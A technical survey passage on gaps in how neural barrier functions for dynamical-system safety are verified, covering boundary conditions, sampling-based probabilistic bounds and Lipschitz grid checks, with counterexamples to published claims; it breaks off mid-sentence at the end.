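# Soundness gaps in verifying learned barrier functions

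## What a barrier function must satisfy and what counts as a proof

A barrier function is a function of a dynamical system's state whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the states it must never enter. Engineers use barrier functions to argue that cars, quadrotors and walking robots stay safe. As with a Lyapunov function in stability theory, showing that one function satisfies a few inequalities at every state proves a property of infinitely many trajectories without computing them.

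Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. They searched for polynomial barrier functions by convex optimisation, which works best when the system is also polynomial. Researchers have since trained neural networks as barrier functions, because a network can take on far more shapes and puts few restrictions on the dynamics. But training only makes a network satisfy the inequalities approximately, so someone still has to prove that they hold at every state. Published papers use the word "verified" for checks of very different strength.

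### The three conditions

Take a system whose state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and changes over time according to

ẋ = f(x).

Here ẋ is the rate of change of x, and the vector field f gives the direction and speed of motion at each state. The field is usually assumed to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state it changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory. The problem also specifies an initial set, where the system may start, and an unsafe set, which it must never enter.

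Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give the definition in its most general form. A continuous function h is a barrier function if

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state,
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state, and
3. the set C of all states with h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant, so that no trajectory starting in C ever leaves it.

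Safety follows at once: the system starts in C, stays in C, and C contains no unsafe state. (Many papers write B = −h and reverse the inequalities, which changes nothing of substance.)

Prajna and Jadbabaie give an example with two state variables, where ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + (p/3)x₁³ − x₂, and p is an unknown constant between 0.9 and 1.1. The initial set is a disc around (1.5, 0) and the unsafe set is a smaller disc around (−1, −1). The initial disc contains an equilibrium from which nearby trajectories depart arbitrarily slowly, so no reachability calculation over a fixed length of time can determine exactly whether the system is safe. A barrier function of degree four proves that it is safe for all time and for every p in the interval.

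### The test at the boundary

The first two conditions concern the values of h and the third concerns trajectories, which are what the method was meant to avoid. In practice researchers replace the third condition with an inequality on the Lie derivative, the rate at which h changes as the system moves. For a smooth h this is the gradient of h times the vector field, ∇h(x)·f(x), and the test is

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

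A trajectory that leaves C must pass through a state where h = 0, so the test requires that h not be decreasing there. For example, if ẋ = −x and h = 1 − x², then C is the interval from −1 to 1. The Lie derivative of h is 2x², which equals 2 at both ends, so a state that starts in C never leaves it.

The test goes back to a theorem Nagumo published in 1942. As *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem, C is forward invariant exactly when the test holds, provided that the gradient of h is nonzero wherever h = 0. The theorem is false without this condition, which is easy to omit.

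Let ẋ = 1 and h = −x³, so that C is the set x ≤ 0. The gradient and the Lie derivative both equal −3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only state where h = 0. Since 0 ≥ 0, the test passes. But a state that starts at 0 is at x = t after time t, so it leaves C immediately. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) uses the mirror image of this example, h = x³ with ẋ = −1.

The test goes wrong because it relies on the gradient to identify which direction leads out of the set. When the gradient vanishes, its product with f is zero whatever f is, so the inequality holds for motion in any direction. If the same set is described by h = −x, the gradient and the Lie derivative are both −1, and the test correctly fails. The test can therefore give different answers for the same set and the same system, depending on which function describes the set.

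The first theorem in Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper uses the boundary test with no requirement on the gradient. If the initial set is −2 ≤ x ≤ −1 and the unsafe set is 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, then h = −x³ meets every hypothesis of that theorem, yet a state that starts at −1 enters the unsafe set two time units later. Their more restrictive result, which requires the Lie derivative to be nonnegative at every state and not only where h = 0, does not have this problem. Ames and colleagues point out that an influential 2017 paper on control barrier functions also did not state the gradient requirement, although its proof needs it because it relies on Nagumo's theorem.

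The simplest fix is a strict inequality. *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) requires the Lie derivative to be strictly positive wherever h = 0. The Lie derivative is the inner product of the gradient of h and the vector field, so any candidate that passes has a nonzero gradient on the boundary. Some valid barrier functions fail this test, namely those where the motion runs along the boundary. The test also assumes that h has a gradient, but a network built from ReLU units, max(0, z), has none at the kinks between its linear pieces.

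### The stronger inequality for systems with inputs

Most systems of interest have a control input u, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with limits on the values u may take. A control barrier function needs only that at each state some allowed input makes

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is a constant multiple of h. Where h = 0 the inequality reduces to the boundary test. Deep inside C, where h is large, it lets h fall quickly, and it tightens as the boundary approaches. Designers like this form because it constrains the input at every state. A rule that applied only on the boundary itself would switch on abruptly and make the controller sensitive to noise.

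The region where the inequality holds matters as much as the inequality itself. If it holds on an open region around C, including states just outside C, then C is forward invariant even if the gradient vanishes, as Konda and colleagues prove for a wider class of α. If a trajectory passed from h = 0 to h < 0, α(h) would be negative there and h would have to increase by the inequality, so h could not have become negative.

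Checking the inequality only on C does not prove that the state stays in C. Konda and colleagues show this with their cubic example. In the version with ẋ = 1 and h = −x³, let α(h) = 3h^(2/3) for h ≥ 0 and extend it to negative h as an odd function. On C, where x ≤ 0, the Lie derivative is −3x² and α(h) is 3x², so their sum is zero and the check passes, yet the state still leaves C. Just outside C the sum is −6x², so a check over a slightly larger region would have caught the error.

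Recent papers on neural barrier functions often use the weaker version. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) both define the condition only on h ≥ 0 and include no requirement on the gradient. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on α. If α(h) is a constant k times h, then h can fall no faster than exponentially, so a trajectory that starts with h > 0 never reaches zero. The guarantee is then in doubt only for trajectories that start exactly on the boundary. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check has this linear form, which makes it considerably safer than their definition.

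*Pegasus* (2020), a paper on a tool that generates invariants for continuous systems, lists other variants: convex, exponential-type and vector barrier certificates. They differ in the conditions they place on the Lie derivative.

### Proof as a failed search for counterexamples

Each condition is a claim about all states in some region, usually infinitely many. A verifier therefore works with the negation. For the strict version of the boundary test, Edwards and colleagues look for a state x that satisfies at least one of the following:

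- x is an initial state and h(x) < 0
- x is an unsafe state and h(x) ≥ 0
- h(x) = 0 and ∇h(x)·f(x) ≤ 0

Any such x is a counterexample, and one is enough to reject the candidate, a trained network proposed as a barrier function but not yet proved to be one. Rejection does not show that the system is unsafe, since another function might be a barrier function. If no such x exists, the candidate is a barrier function. Proving that none exists is the hard part, because failing to find one is not a proof. Some solvers can prove this for formulas over the real numbers, and return "unsat", meaning that no state satisfies the formula.

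A check is sound if it never accepts a false candidate, and complete if it accepts every true one. Either property alone is easy to get, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Unsoundness is the more serious failure for safety, because an unsound check certifies a system that may crash, whereas an incomplete one wastes a good candidate and some computing time.

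Soundness is relative to a claim. Henzinger and colleagues write it as the implication that if the verdict is 1, the condition holds. Their check runs while the system operates and covers the states the system might visit within a short horizon, so it can be sound for that claim without showing that h is a barrier function on the whole state space.

A solver's answer proves a system safe only if the answer is correct and the formula it checked implies forward invariance. Solver soundness guarantees only the first condition. In the cubic example, a sound solver correctly returns unsat when asked for a state with h(x) = 0 and ∇h(x)·f(x) < 0, but that result does not imply forward invariance.

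### Why a zero training loss is not a proof

Training turns the same conditions into penalties on sampled states. With h nonnegative on the safe side, the loss that Edwards and colleagues give as an example is

L = (1/N_I) Σ m(−h(x)) + (1/N_U) Σ m(h(x)) + (1/N) Σ m(−∇h(x)·f(x)).

The first sum runs over N_I sampled initial states and the second over N_U sampled unsafe states. The third runs over N samples from the whole state space but includes only those where h is within a small ε of zero. The function m grows with its argument, so states on the wrong side of an inequality add more to the loss. In the simplest case, m(z) = max(0, z), and the loss is zero exactly when no sampled state lies on the wrong side.

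A zero loss does not prove that h is a barrier function, even with millions of samples. Given any true barrier function h and any finite set of samples, we can pick an unsafe state that is not a sample and add to h a narrow bump that lifts it above zero there and vanishes before the nearest sample. The values and gradients at the samples don't change, so the loss stays the same, but C now contains an unsafe state. Ruling out such a bump requires some further fact about h, such as a limit on how fast it can change.

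Random samples almost never land exactly on h = 0, so Edwards and colleagues take the third sum over a band around it. If no samples fall in the band, the sum is zero only because it has no terms.

Training and verification usually alternate. The verifier searches for a counterexample, the trainer adds it to the samples (Edwards and colleagues also add nearby points), and training resumes. Any proof comes entirely from the final search, which returns unsat, and the earlier rounds add nothing to it. The loop may never finish. On three safety benchmarks with ten runs each, Edwards and colleagues obtained a verified function in ten, seven and nine runs within their limit of 25 rounds. The other four runs found no proof, but this casts no doubt on the 26 successes.

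### What to ask of a verified barrier function

The word "verified" leaves five questions open, and the answers decide what a published guarantee is worth.

- Which formula did the authors check? The strict boundary test, the non-strict one and the α form prove different things, and the non-strict test needs a separate check that the gradient is nonzero.
- Over which region? Edwards and colleagues illustrate solvers with a toy network, tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, which is never negative for x ≥ 0. At x = −2 it is about −0.49. A barrier function may fail in the same way just beyond the region checked, and Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorems accordingly cover only trajectories that stay within the stated state space.
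- Under what assumptions? Every proof concerns a model f, and a real machine may move differently. Others are more technical. Ren and colleagues assume that h is zero only on the boundary of C, which a network that is exactly zero over a whole patch of states would violate.
- By what arithmetic? The theorems are about real numbers, and computers mostly round. Edwards and colleagues round the network's coefficients before the solver runs, so their proof holds for the rounded network. It would not automatically carry over to the original.
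- For which controller? Edwards and colleagues train a controller alongside the barrier function and prove safety for the system under that particular controller. Vertovec and colleagues prove that a suitable input exists at each state, which is a different claim. Take ẋ = u with u between −1 and 1, and h = x. At every state in C the input u = 0 satisfies the inequality, so h is a control barrier function, but a controller that always outputs −1 drives the state straight out of C. The guarantee reaches only controllers that pick their inputs from the permitted ones, and Konda and colleagues require the controller to be continuous as well. A permitted input at every state does not by itself ensure that a continuous choice exists.

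## Evidence from sampled states and simulated runs

Many papers on neural barrier functions offer no proof. They draw states at random, or simulate the system from random starting points, and report how often failures occur. These tests take little computation and work in any number of dimensions, and statistical methods can turn their results into a precise claim. That claim is weaker than forward invariance, and its value depends a good deal on whether the test counts states or trajectories.

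### Two early papers

Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained controllers and barrier functions together for groups of agents that must reach their goals without colliding. They tested them in simulation with up to 1,024 agents and reported a safety rate averaged over agents and time steps. This average can be very high even if every run contains a collision. Suppose 32 agents move for 1,000 steps, and in each run two of them collide and overlap for 10 steps. Only 20 of the 32,000 agent-steps in each run are unsafe, so the safety rate is 99.94%.

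In their abstract, Qin and colleagues offer "generalization guarantees for certain function classes". These guarantees bound the share of new trajectories on which the barrier conditions fail. They come with the caveat that, in closed-loop operation, the controller influences which states the system visits, so the trajectories used in training may not resemble the ones it later produces. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee 100% safety.

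In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained one network to serve as both a Lyapunov function and a barrier function, for tasks such as keeping a car on a planned path. They promise "safety and stability guarantees" in the abstract, but these depend on the network meeting its conditions everywhere. They trained it only on sampled states and do not claim to have verified it exhaustively. Their evidence consists of safety rates in simulation and violations measured on two-dimensional slices of the state space. Such a slice has zero volume in a space of three or more dimensions, so finding no violations on it puts no limit on the share of states elsewhere that violate the conditions.

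Dawson and colleagues defend the remaining violations with the theory of "almost Lyapunov" functions, which shows that a system can remain stable when the Lyapunov condition fails in a small enough region. The idea carries over to barrier functions to some extent. If h falls at a rate of at most M in the region where the barrier condition fails, and a trajectory spends at most time τ there, then h loses at most Mτ. A trajectory that enters the region with h greater than Mτ therefore stays in C, the set where h ≥ 0. But τ can be large even when the region's volume is small, because a trajectory can stay indefinitely inside a thin tube that has almost no volume. Closing this gap requires a bound on how fast h and the vector field change, which a violation rate does not provide.

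### What a clean sample proves

Fix a candidate, draw N states independently from some distribution, and let p be the share of states, weighted by that distribution, at which the candidate violates a condition. The chance that all N states pass is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were greater than ln(1/β)/N, this chance would be less than β. So when all N states pass, we can say with confidence 1 − β that

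p ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is about 3, so 3,000 samples with no bad states limit the share of bad states to 0.1%. The confidence level means that a candidate with more than 0.1% bad states would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of dimensions.

Conformal prediction extends this to samples with some violations. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) applies it to control barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. The method scores each held-out state by how far it is from satisfying a condition, with a positive score if the condition fails. It takes the l-th largest of the N scores as a threshold q̂. A new state then scores at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε depends on N, l and the chosen confidence. If l = 1, the requirement on ε is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the bound derived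 above. A larger l discards more of the worst scores, which lowers the threshold but raises ε.

The theorem concerns the threshold q̂, not zero, so if q̂ is positive, most states may violate the condition by up to q̂ without contradicting the theorem. MS and colleagues treat the initial, unsafe and derivative conditions separately and write that "with probability at least 1 − β, the following holds simultaneously for each constraint set". This slightly overstates the confidence that all three bounds hold, which is only about 1 − 3β because each bound can fail with probability β.

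### Why a tiny share of bad states can be fatal

The boundary h = 0 normally has zero volume, so random sampling cannot test the condition that applies only there. It can test the stronger inequality with α(h), because a strict violation at the boundary extends to a region around it. But that region can be too small for sampling to find, and a violation on one part of the boundary may be enough to let every trajectory escape.

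Take ẋ₁ = 1.001 − x₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₂, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², so that C is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Let every state outside the disc be unsafe, and let α(h) = 2h. The left side of the inequality simplifies to

∇h(x)·f(x) + 2h(x) = 2 − 2.002x₁,

which is negative only where x₁ is greater than about 0.999. Within the disc this is a sliver at the right-hand edge that covers about 0.002% of the area, or one state in 53,000. A test on 3,000 uniformly drawn states comes back clean about 94% of the time.

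Yet every trajectory heads for the point (1.001, 0), which lies outside the disc, so all of them leave C and become unsafe. The one that starts at the centre takes about 6.9 time units to leave. The candidate violates its conditions at only 0.002% of the states. The statistical bound on that fraction is correct, but it gives almost no information about safety. Conversely, a candidate may violate its conditions at many states that no trajectory from the initial set visits.

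### Bounds on the share of bad trajectories

Bounding the share of bad trajectories requires sampling trajectories. In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) draw random initial states and follow each trajectory up to a fixed time T. They allow h to fall along the way, but its rate of fall must stay below d/T, where d is the gap between its lowest value on the initial set and its highest value on the unsafe set. A trajectory that respects this limit cannot cross the gap by time T, so it is safe until then, whatever happens on other trajectories.

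One paper tested a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, using 1,000 trajectories in each of five repetitions. The average result was 99% confidence that at most 1.5% of trajectories violate the conditions. The paper's formula gives the probability that the conditions hold for one new trajectory. But the paper describes this by saying that a certificate "will remain a valid certificate with probability at least 1 − ε", which a reader could take to mean that h has a 98.5% chance of being a barrier function. If even one initial state leads to an unsafe one, h is not a barrier function.

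The 1.5% bound relies on the sign of h on the initial and unsafe sets, which Rickard and colleagues check only at grid points. They consider the grid dense enough for an accurate approximation. Because these two conditions do not depend on the trajectory, if h is nonnegative at even one unsafe state between grid points, every trajectory counts as a violation under their definition and the bound is false.

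When the dynamics are known, simulation is also a simpler way to support a claim about trajectories, and it requires no barrier function. If we simulate 1,000 fresh runs and none becomes unsafe, the basic bound limits the share of unsafe runs to 0.46% at 99% confidence. A barrier function adds a quantity that a controller can use to choose its inputs, but the bound on trajectories does not establish that this quantity is reliable for that purpose.

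The method in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) likewise classifies states by what can happen afterwards. A network V_θ approximates a value function V, which is positive at states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system safe. The researchers then subtract a constant δ from the network's output, chosen so that

P(V ≤ 0 | V_θ > δ) < ε.

Among the states that the shifted network labels safe, the fraction from which no controller can maintain safety is therefore less than ε. This does not show that a particular controller maintains safety from the rest. A controller based on the network relies on the network's gradient, which the shift leaves unchanged, including any errors.

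### Testing on states that training has used

We derived the bound ln(1/β)/N by assuming that the candidate was fixed before we drew the test states. If training used the same states, the bound does not apply, because training adjusts the network until those states pass, and the chance that all N states pass is no longer (1 − p)^N.

The usual remedy is to hold some states back. Otherwise the bound has to account for the fitting. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for systems with random disturbances and known dynamics. Their certificate, a relative of the barrier function, gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal before an unsafe state. They train a network in the ordinary way and then refit only its last layer, so that the conditions hold at N sampled states. The conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, and a theorem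 from scenario optimisation (the theory of optimising under randomly sampled constraints) covers this case. In the notation used here, it requires

N ≥ 2(ln(1/β) + d)/ε,

where d is the number of refitted weights. Fresh states would need only N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε.

With a million samples of a ten-dimensional system, Kong and colleagues show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ that at most 0.013% of states violate a condition. If a million states not used in the fitting had all satisfied the conditions, the bound would have been about 0.002%. The refit was necessary because without it, every case study had at least one sampled state that violated a condition.

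One paper describes the conditions as "guaranteed to hold everywhere except on a set of small measure" and acknowledges that its theorem "does not rule out existence of a violating set". The success probability of 0.999994 it reports for the ten-dimensional system is valid only if the conditions also hold in that exceptional set, which the samples cannot show.

Rickard and colleagues reuse their training trajectories in another way. They keep track of a compression set, a subset of the samples from which the training algorithm would have produced the same network. The remaining samples had no influence on the result, so they can serve as test data. For a subset of size k fixed in advance, the chance of wrongly accepting a network with more than a share ε of bad trajectories is at most

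(N choose k)(1 − ε)^(N − k).

The first factor is the number of subsets that might have determined the network. Rickard and colleagues use a related formula that also works when k is known only after training.

Repeated calibration raises a similar problem. *CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its networks as "formally verified NCBFs with probabilistic guarantees" (NCBF: neural control barrier function). The method trains a network, computes its conformal threshold, uses it as a safety margin for retraining, and repeats until the threshold reaches zero. Only the final network's threshold supports the guarantee, and only if it comes from states that no earlier round used. Even with fresh states, each round is another chance for a bad network to pass. Over K rounds the basic bound becomes ln(K/β)/N, so with 25 rounds and 3,000 clean states per round it is about 0.21% instead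 of 0.1%.

MS and colleagues build on this method, and their printed algorithm has a more serious flaw. It calibrates the network on held-out states, retrains it with the resulting margins and returns it without calibrating it again, so the theorem applies only to the network before retraining. Their text describes a loop that continues until no threshold is positive. This would fix the flaw if each round used new states, but the loop may stop before then if it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

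Their simulations cannot make up for the missing calibration. For a simple wheeled vehicle, they simulated 100 trajectories and reported safety rates of 98.8%, 99.1% and 99.4% as the training set grew. Counting safe runs out of 100 would give whole percentages, so the rates must involve some other kind of averaging. Even if all 100 runs had been safe, they could only show with 95% confidence that the share of unsafe runs is below about 3%.

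### The case for a probabilistic guarantee

Researchers who publish such bounds argue that stronger guarantees may be infeasible in high dimensions. Tayal and colleagues object that methods based on Lipschitz constants need dense samples and produce overly restrictive safe sets. Lin and Bansal (2024), in *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction*, regard outlier errors as inevitable in a learned function. They prefer a method that tolerates some of these errors but gives a weaker probabilistic guarantee.

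Statistical guarantees can take far less computation than guarantees that cover every state or trajectory. On a five-dimensional system, Kong and colleagues needed about 32 hours to train a certificate whose conditions provably hold everywhere, and 31 seconds for the statistical version with a million samples. In ten dimensions they ran only the statistical version. For a four-dimensional system, Rickard and colleagues calculate that an earlier sampling method, which aims to show that every trajectory is safe, would need at least 10¹⁹ samples and still give a uselessly low confidence. Their own method needed 100 trajectories, but its bound on the risk was 21%.

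A claim presented as probabilistic can be true, and an engineer may reasonably prefer it to no claim. But a bound on the share of bad states is less informative in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, a cube half as wide as the state space in every direction fills only 1/1,024 of its volume, so 3,000 clean samples cannot rule out a failure region of about that size. If states are drawn uniformly, the 0.013% bound that Kong and colleagues obtain would still allow a ten-dimensional failure cube 41% as wide as the state space.

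Bounds on trajectories avoid this difficulty because each run either fails or does not, however many dimensions the system has. However, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure, with starting states drawn from the distribution the system will meet in use.

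## Grid checks that rely on a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the barrier condition can change between sampled states. Checking a finite set of points can therefore prove that the condition holds at every state in a region. This guarantee is deterministic, and several papers call it formal verification. The argument is correct, but errors in published versions tend to be in the value used for the constant or in how well the points cover the region.

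### The covering argument

Let q(x) ≥ 0 be the inequality to prove, for example the one with α(h), and suppose that

1. q is at least γ at every grid point,
2. every state in the region lies within a distance r of some grid point, and
3. q has Lipschitz constant L, so that |q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y.

Take any state x, and let x_i be a grid point within r of it. Then

q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − L‖x − x_i‖ ≥ γ − Lr.

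So if Lr ≤ γ, q is nonnegative throughout the region. The same argument covers the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, with h or −h in place of q.

This check is sound but incomplete, because it requires a margin γ that a true barrier function need not have. For example, if ẋ = 0, no trajectory leaves any set, but q equals α(h), which is zero at the boundary of C, so there is no margin there. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe a related difficulty in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, where h must fall from a positive margin at the safe samples to a negative one at the unsafe samples. It cannot do this over a short distance if its Lipschitz constant is small. They therefore drop the positive-margin requirement for safe samples that lie too close to unsafe ones, which makes the guaranteed set smaller.

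### What the constant has to include

The function q contains the gradient of h, so a Lipschitz constant for h alone is not enough. Write F(x) for the vector field under the chosen input and let α(h) = kh, so that q(x) = ∇h(x)·F(x) + kh(x). For two states x and y,

∇h(x)·F(x) − ∇h(y)·F(y) = (∇h(x) − ∇h(y))·F(y) + ∇h(x)·(F(x) − F(y)).

Let M_F be the largest size of F in the region, and let L_F, L_h and L_∇h be Lipschitz constants of F, h and the gradient of h. The gradient is never larger than L_h, so

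L ≤ L_∇h M_F + L_h L_F + kL_h.

The first term is the easiest to forget. It requires a bound on the second derivative of h, which is much harder to obtain for a neural network than a bound on its slope.

If the control input depends on the state, L_F must also account for how fast the input changes with the state. Robey and colleagues avoid this by holding the input fixed over the ball around each sample, which the definition of a control barrier function permits.

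Systems that move in discrete steps need no gradient, because their condition compares h at the next state with h at the current one. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives the required margin for a system with a neural controller as

τL_B(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)),

where τ is the covering radius and L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function, the dynamics and the controller. An error of τ in the state changes the input by at most L_πτ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the barrier function by at most L_B times that. The remaining τL_B comes from the current state. A ReLU network can pass such a check, since its output is Lipschitz even though its gradient jumps.

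### The number of grid points

Suppose the region is the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, with L = 10 in the sup norm (the largest difference in any coordinate) and γ = 0.1. Then r can be at most 0.01. Each grid point covers a width of 0.02 along each axis, so each axis needs 100 points. The grid therefore has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. A computer that evaluates 100 million points a second would take about three hours to check the six-dimensional grid and about 30,000 years to check a ten-dimensional one.

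The number of grid points needed depends on L and γ only through the ratio L/γ. Multiplying h by ten leaves this ratio unchanged when α is linear, because it multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten. Halving the ratio cuts the number of points by a factor of 2ⁿ, or 64 in six dimensions, so a loose bound on L means checking many more points.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and hope to limit it by covering only the states near expert trajectories. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on exact checks for ReLU barrier functions, calls the dense sampling this approach needs "computationally prohibitive".

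### A false candidate that passes at every grid point

The system ẋ = 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 has initial states from −1 to −0.5 and unsafe states from 0.5 to 1. Every trajectory that starts in the initial set reaches the unsafe set, so no barrier function exists. A grid of 100 points at −0.99, −0.97, …, 0.99 gives r = 0.01.

Let h(−1) = 1, and let h rise with slope 1 within 0.005 of each grid point and fall with slope −3 everywhere else. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of about 200 units can represent this function exactly. From one grid point to the next, h rises by a total of 0.01 and falls by 0.03, so it stays within 0.01 of −x on the whole interval. It is therefore positive on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set.

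At the grid points, h equals −x and its slope is 1. With α(h) = h/2, q there is 1 − x/2, which is at least 0.505. The Lipschitz constant of h is 3. A researcher who used it as L would get Lr = 0.03, far below the margin, and would accept the candidate. The violations all lie in narrow intervals between the grid points, where h is falling and q is between −3.5 and −2.5.

The bound on L derived above prevents this mistake. The slope of h jumps by 4 at every kink, so L_∇h is infinite and no grid is fine enough. The candidate still fails the check if the kinks are rounded off. The average slope between neighbouring grid points is −1, so the slope must fall from 1 to −1 or lower within a distance of 0.01. L_∇h is therefore at least 200, and 200 × 0.01 = 2 exceeds the margin.

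Training can produce such a function because its loss at these grid points is zero. In *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment*, Tayal, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore warn that in continuous time a Lipschitz bound on the network alone does not guarantee safety. For ReLU networks, one can still use a grid to check the signs of h on the initial and unsafe sets, but the derivative condition must be checked differently at the kinks.

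### Constants estimated from data

The covering argument needs an upper bound on L, but sampling gives only a lower bound, because the slope between any two sampled states is at most L and may be much less. In the example above, q equals 1 − x/2 at every grid point, so comparing grid points gives an estimate of 0.5, although q's Lipschitz constant is infinite.

The certification algorithm in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) needs the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop dynamics, which include a controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step. The paper suggests estimating this constant by sampling many pairs of states, but it describes the result as a lower bound, so a certificate that relies on it may be unsound. It also mentions a sound alternative, which is to bound the controller's Lipschitz constant and combine that bound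 with the constant of the open-loop dynamics.

A more careful estimate uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) states that its theorem requires an upper bound on the constant, but allows the user to estimate it from data. The user records the largest slopes among sampled pairs, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to them, and takes the upper end of that distribution as L. This estimate is better than the plain maximum because it can exceed every slope in the data. But it is still extrapolated from the sampled slopes. If the function is steep only in a small region that no pair touched, that region has no effect on the fit.

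The same paper derives a proper bound for quadratic barrier functions xᵀPx, but the bound depends on the size of the matrix P, whose entries in turn depend on the bound. One way to avoid this circularity is to cap the size of P before the search begins.

There is no need to estimate L_h for a neural network with known weights. Each layer stretches distances by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and common activation functions do not stretch them, so the product of the norms is a valid upper bound, though usually far too large. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, but methods based on semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices without negative eigenvalues) give valid bounds between the exact constant and the product of the norms. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, notes that the constant can be hard to estimate and that an upper bound on it can be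 very loose.

### Points that do not cover the region

A grid's covering radius depends on the norm. A grid with spacing 2r along each axis puts every state within r of a grid point in the sup norm, but in the Euclidean norm the distance can reach r√n. With the earlier example's grid in six dimensions, q can drop by 0.245 between grid points if L = 10 is a Euclidean constant, which exceeds the margin of 0.1. Keeping the drop within the margin takes about 245 points per axis, or 216 times as many points in total.

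Random points cover a region much less efficiently than a grid. In the two-dimensional example, 10,000 grid points suffice. If we scatter 10,000 points at random over the same 10,000 cells, about 37% of the cells are left empty. One way to be sure of the covering radius is to cut the box into cells of width 0.01 and require a point in each. Meeting that requirement with 95% confidence takes roughly 540,000 random points.

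*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* divides the region into q segments, draws enough points to cover each with confidence 1 − θ, and explicitly claims an overall confidence of (1 − θ)^q. With 100 segments and θ = 0.01, that is only 37%, so high overall confidence requires a much smaller θ. This is the confidence that the points cover the region. If they do, and L is a true upper bound, the condition holds at every state. A user can remove this uncertainty by checking the covering after drawing the points, or by using a grid.

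### Robey and colleagues' planar example

Robey and colleagues say their results are the first on learning provably safe control barrier functions from data. They check their theorem's conditions on a two-dimensional system, where h is a weighted sum of 200 cosines with random frequencies and the safe states form a ring. The margin in the derivative condition is 0.01 and the covering radius is 0.01666. They use the size of the gradient of q at each sample as the Lipschitz constant there, and with these values the margin condition holds at every sample.

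Their theorem, however, asks for a constant that is valid over the whole ball around the sample. The function −0.09 + 0.1 cos(2πx/s), where s is the grid spacing, shows what can happen otherwise. At every grid point it equals 0.01 and has zero gradient, so it passes, yet halfway between grid points it is −0.19. Taylor's theorem supplies the missing term. If M bounds the second derivative of q, then

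q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − ‖∇q(x_i)‖r − ½Mr².

Here the last term is about 0.00014M. It is probably small, since the cosines vary slowly, and one could extend the paper's bound on the second derivative of h to q. However, the published check omits this term.

The samples also leave gaps. The paper defines the verified region as the union of balls around the samples, which lie on circles about 0.033 apart. The stated radius of each ball is half that distance, but a state halfway between two circles and halfway between neighbouring samples can be about 0.02 from the nearest sample, so no ball covers it. By the reported spacing, the verified region is a ring with small holes, although the paper describes it as a full ring.

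The paper offers even less support for its neural networks. They have two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and keep two simulated aircraft apart, a problem with six state variables. Robey and colleagues report that the aircraft avoided each other in simulation from every starting position they tried. The only general way they knew to obtain a Lipschitz constant for a deep network's gradient was to sample after training. The theorem would apply to these networks given the constants and a fine enough covering, but the paper does not supply them.

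### Constants imposed during training

According to Tayal and colleagues, *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems* (Anand and Zamani, 2023) bounds the network's Lipschitz constant during training so that a discrete set of samples can cover the continuous state space. The method applies to discrete-time systems, so it does not need the gradient of h.

The condition evaluates the network at the next state, so L depends on how quickly the next state changes with the current one, as well as on the network. For an unknown system, no finite set of observed transitions can bound that rate, because the dynamics could change sharply between two of them. The bound has to come from another source, such as the physics of the machine. "Formally verified" can therefore mean only that the proof holds if that bound is correct, however large a margin the samples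 show.

Tayal and colleagues extended the approach to continuous-time systems with random disturbances, assuming known dynamics. Their barrier function h has one hidden layer of 20 smooth units. The gradient of such a network is also a one-layer network, whose activation function is the derivative of the original one. They can therefore use matrix inequalities to bound h, its gradient and the second-derivative term that the noise introduces, and include all of these inequalities in training.

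They report that the margin condition holds in both of their examples:

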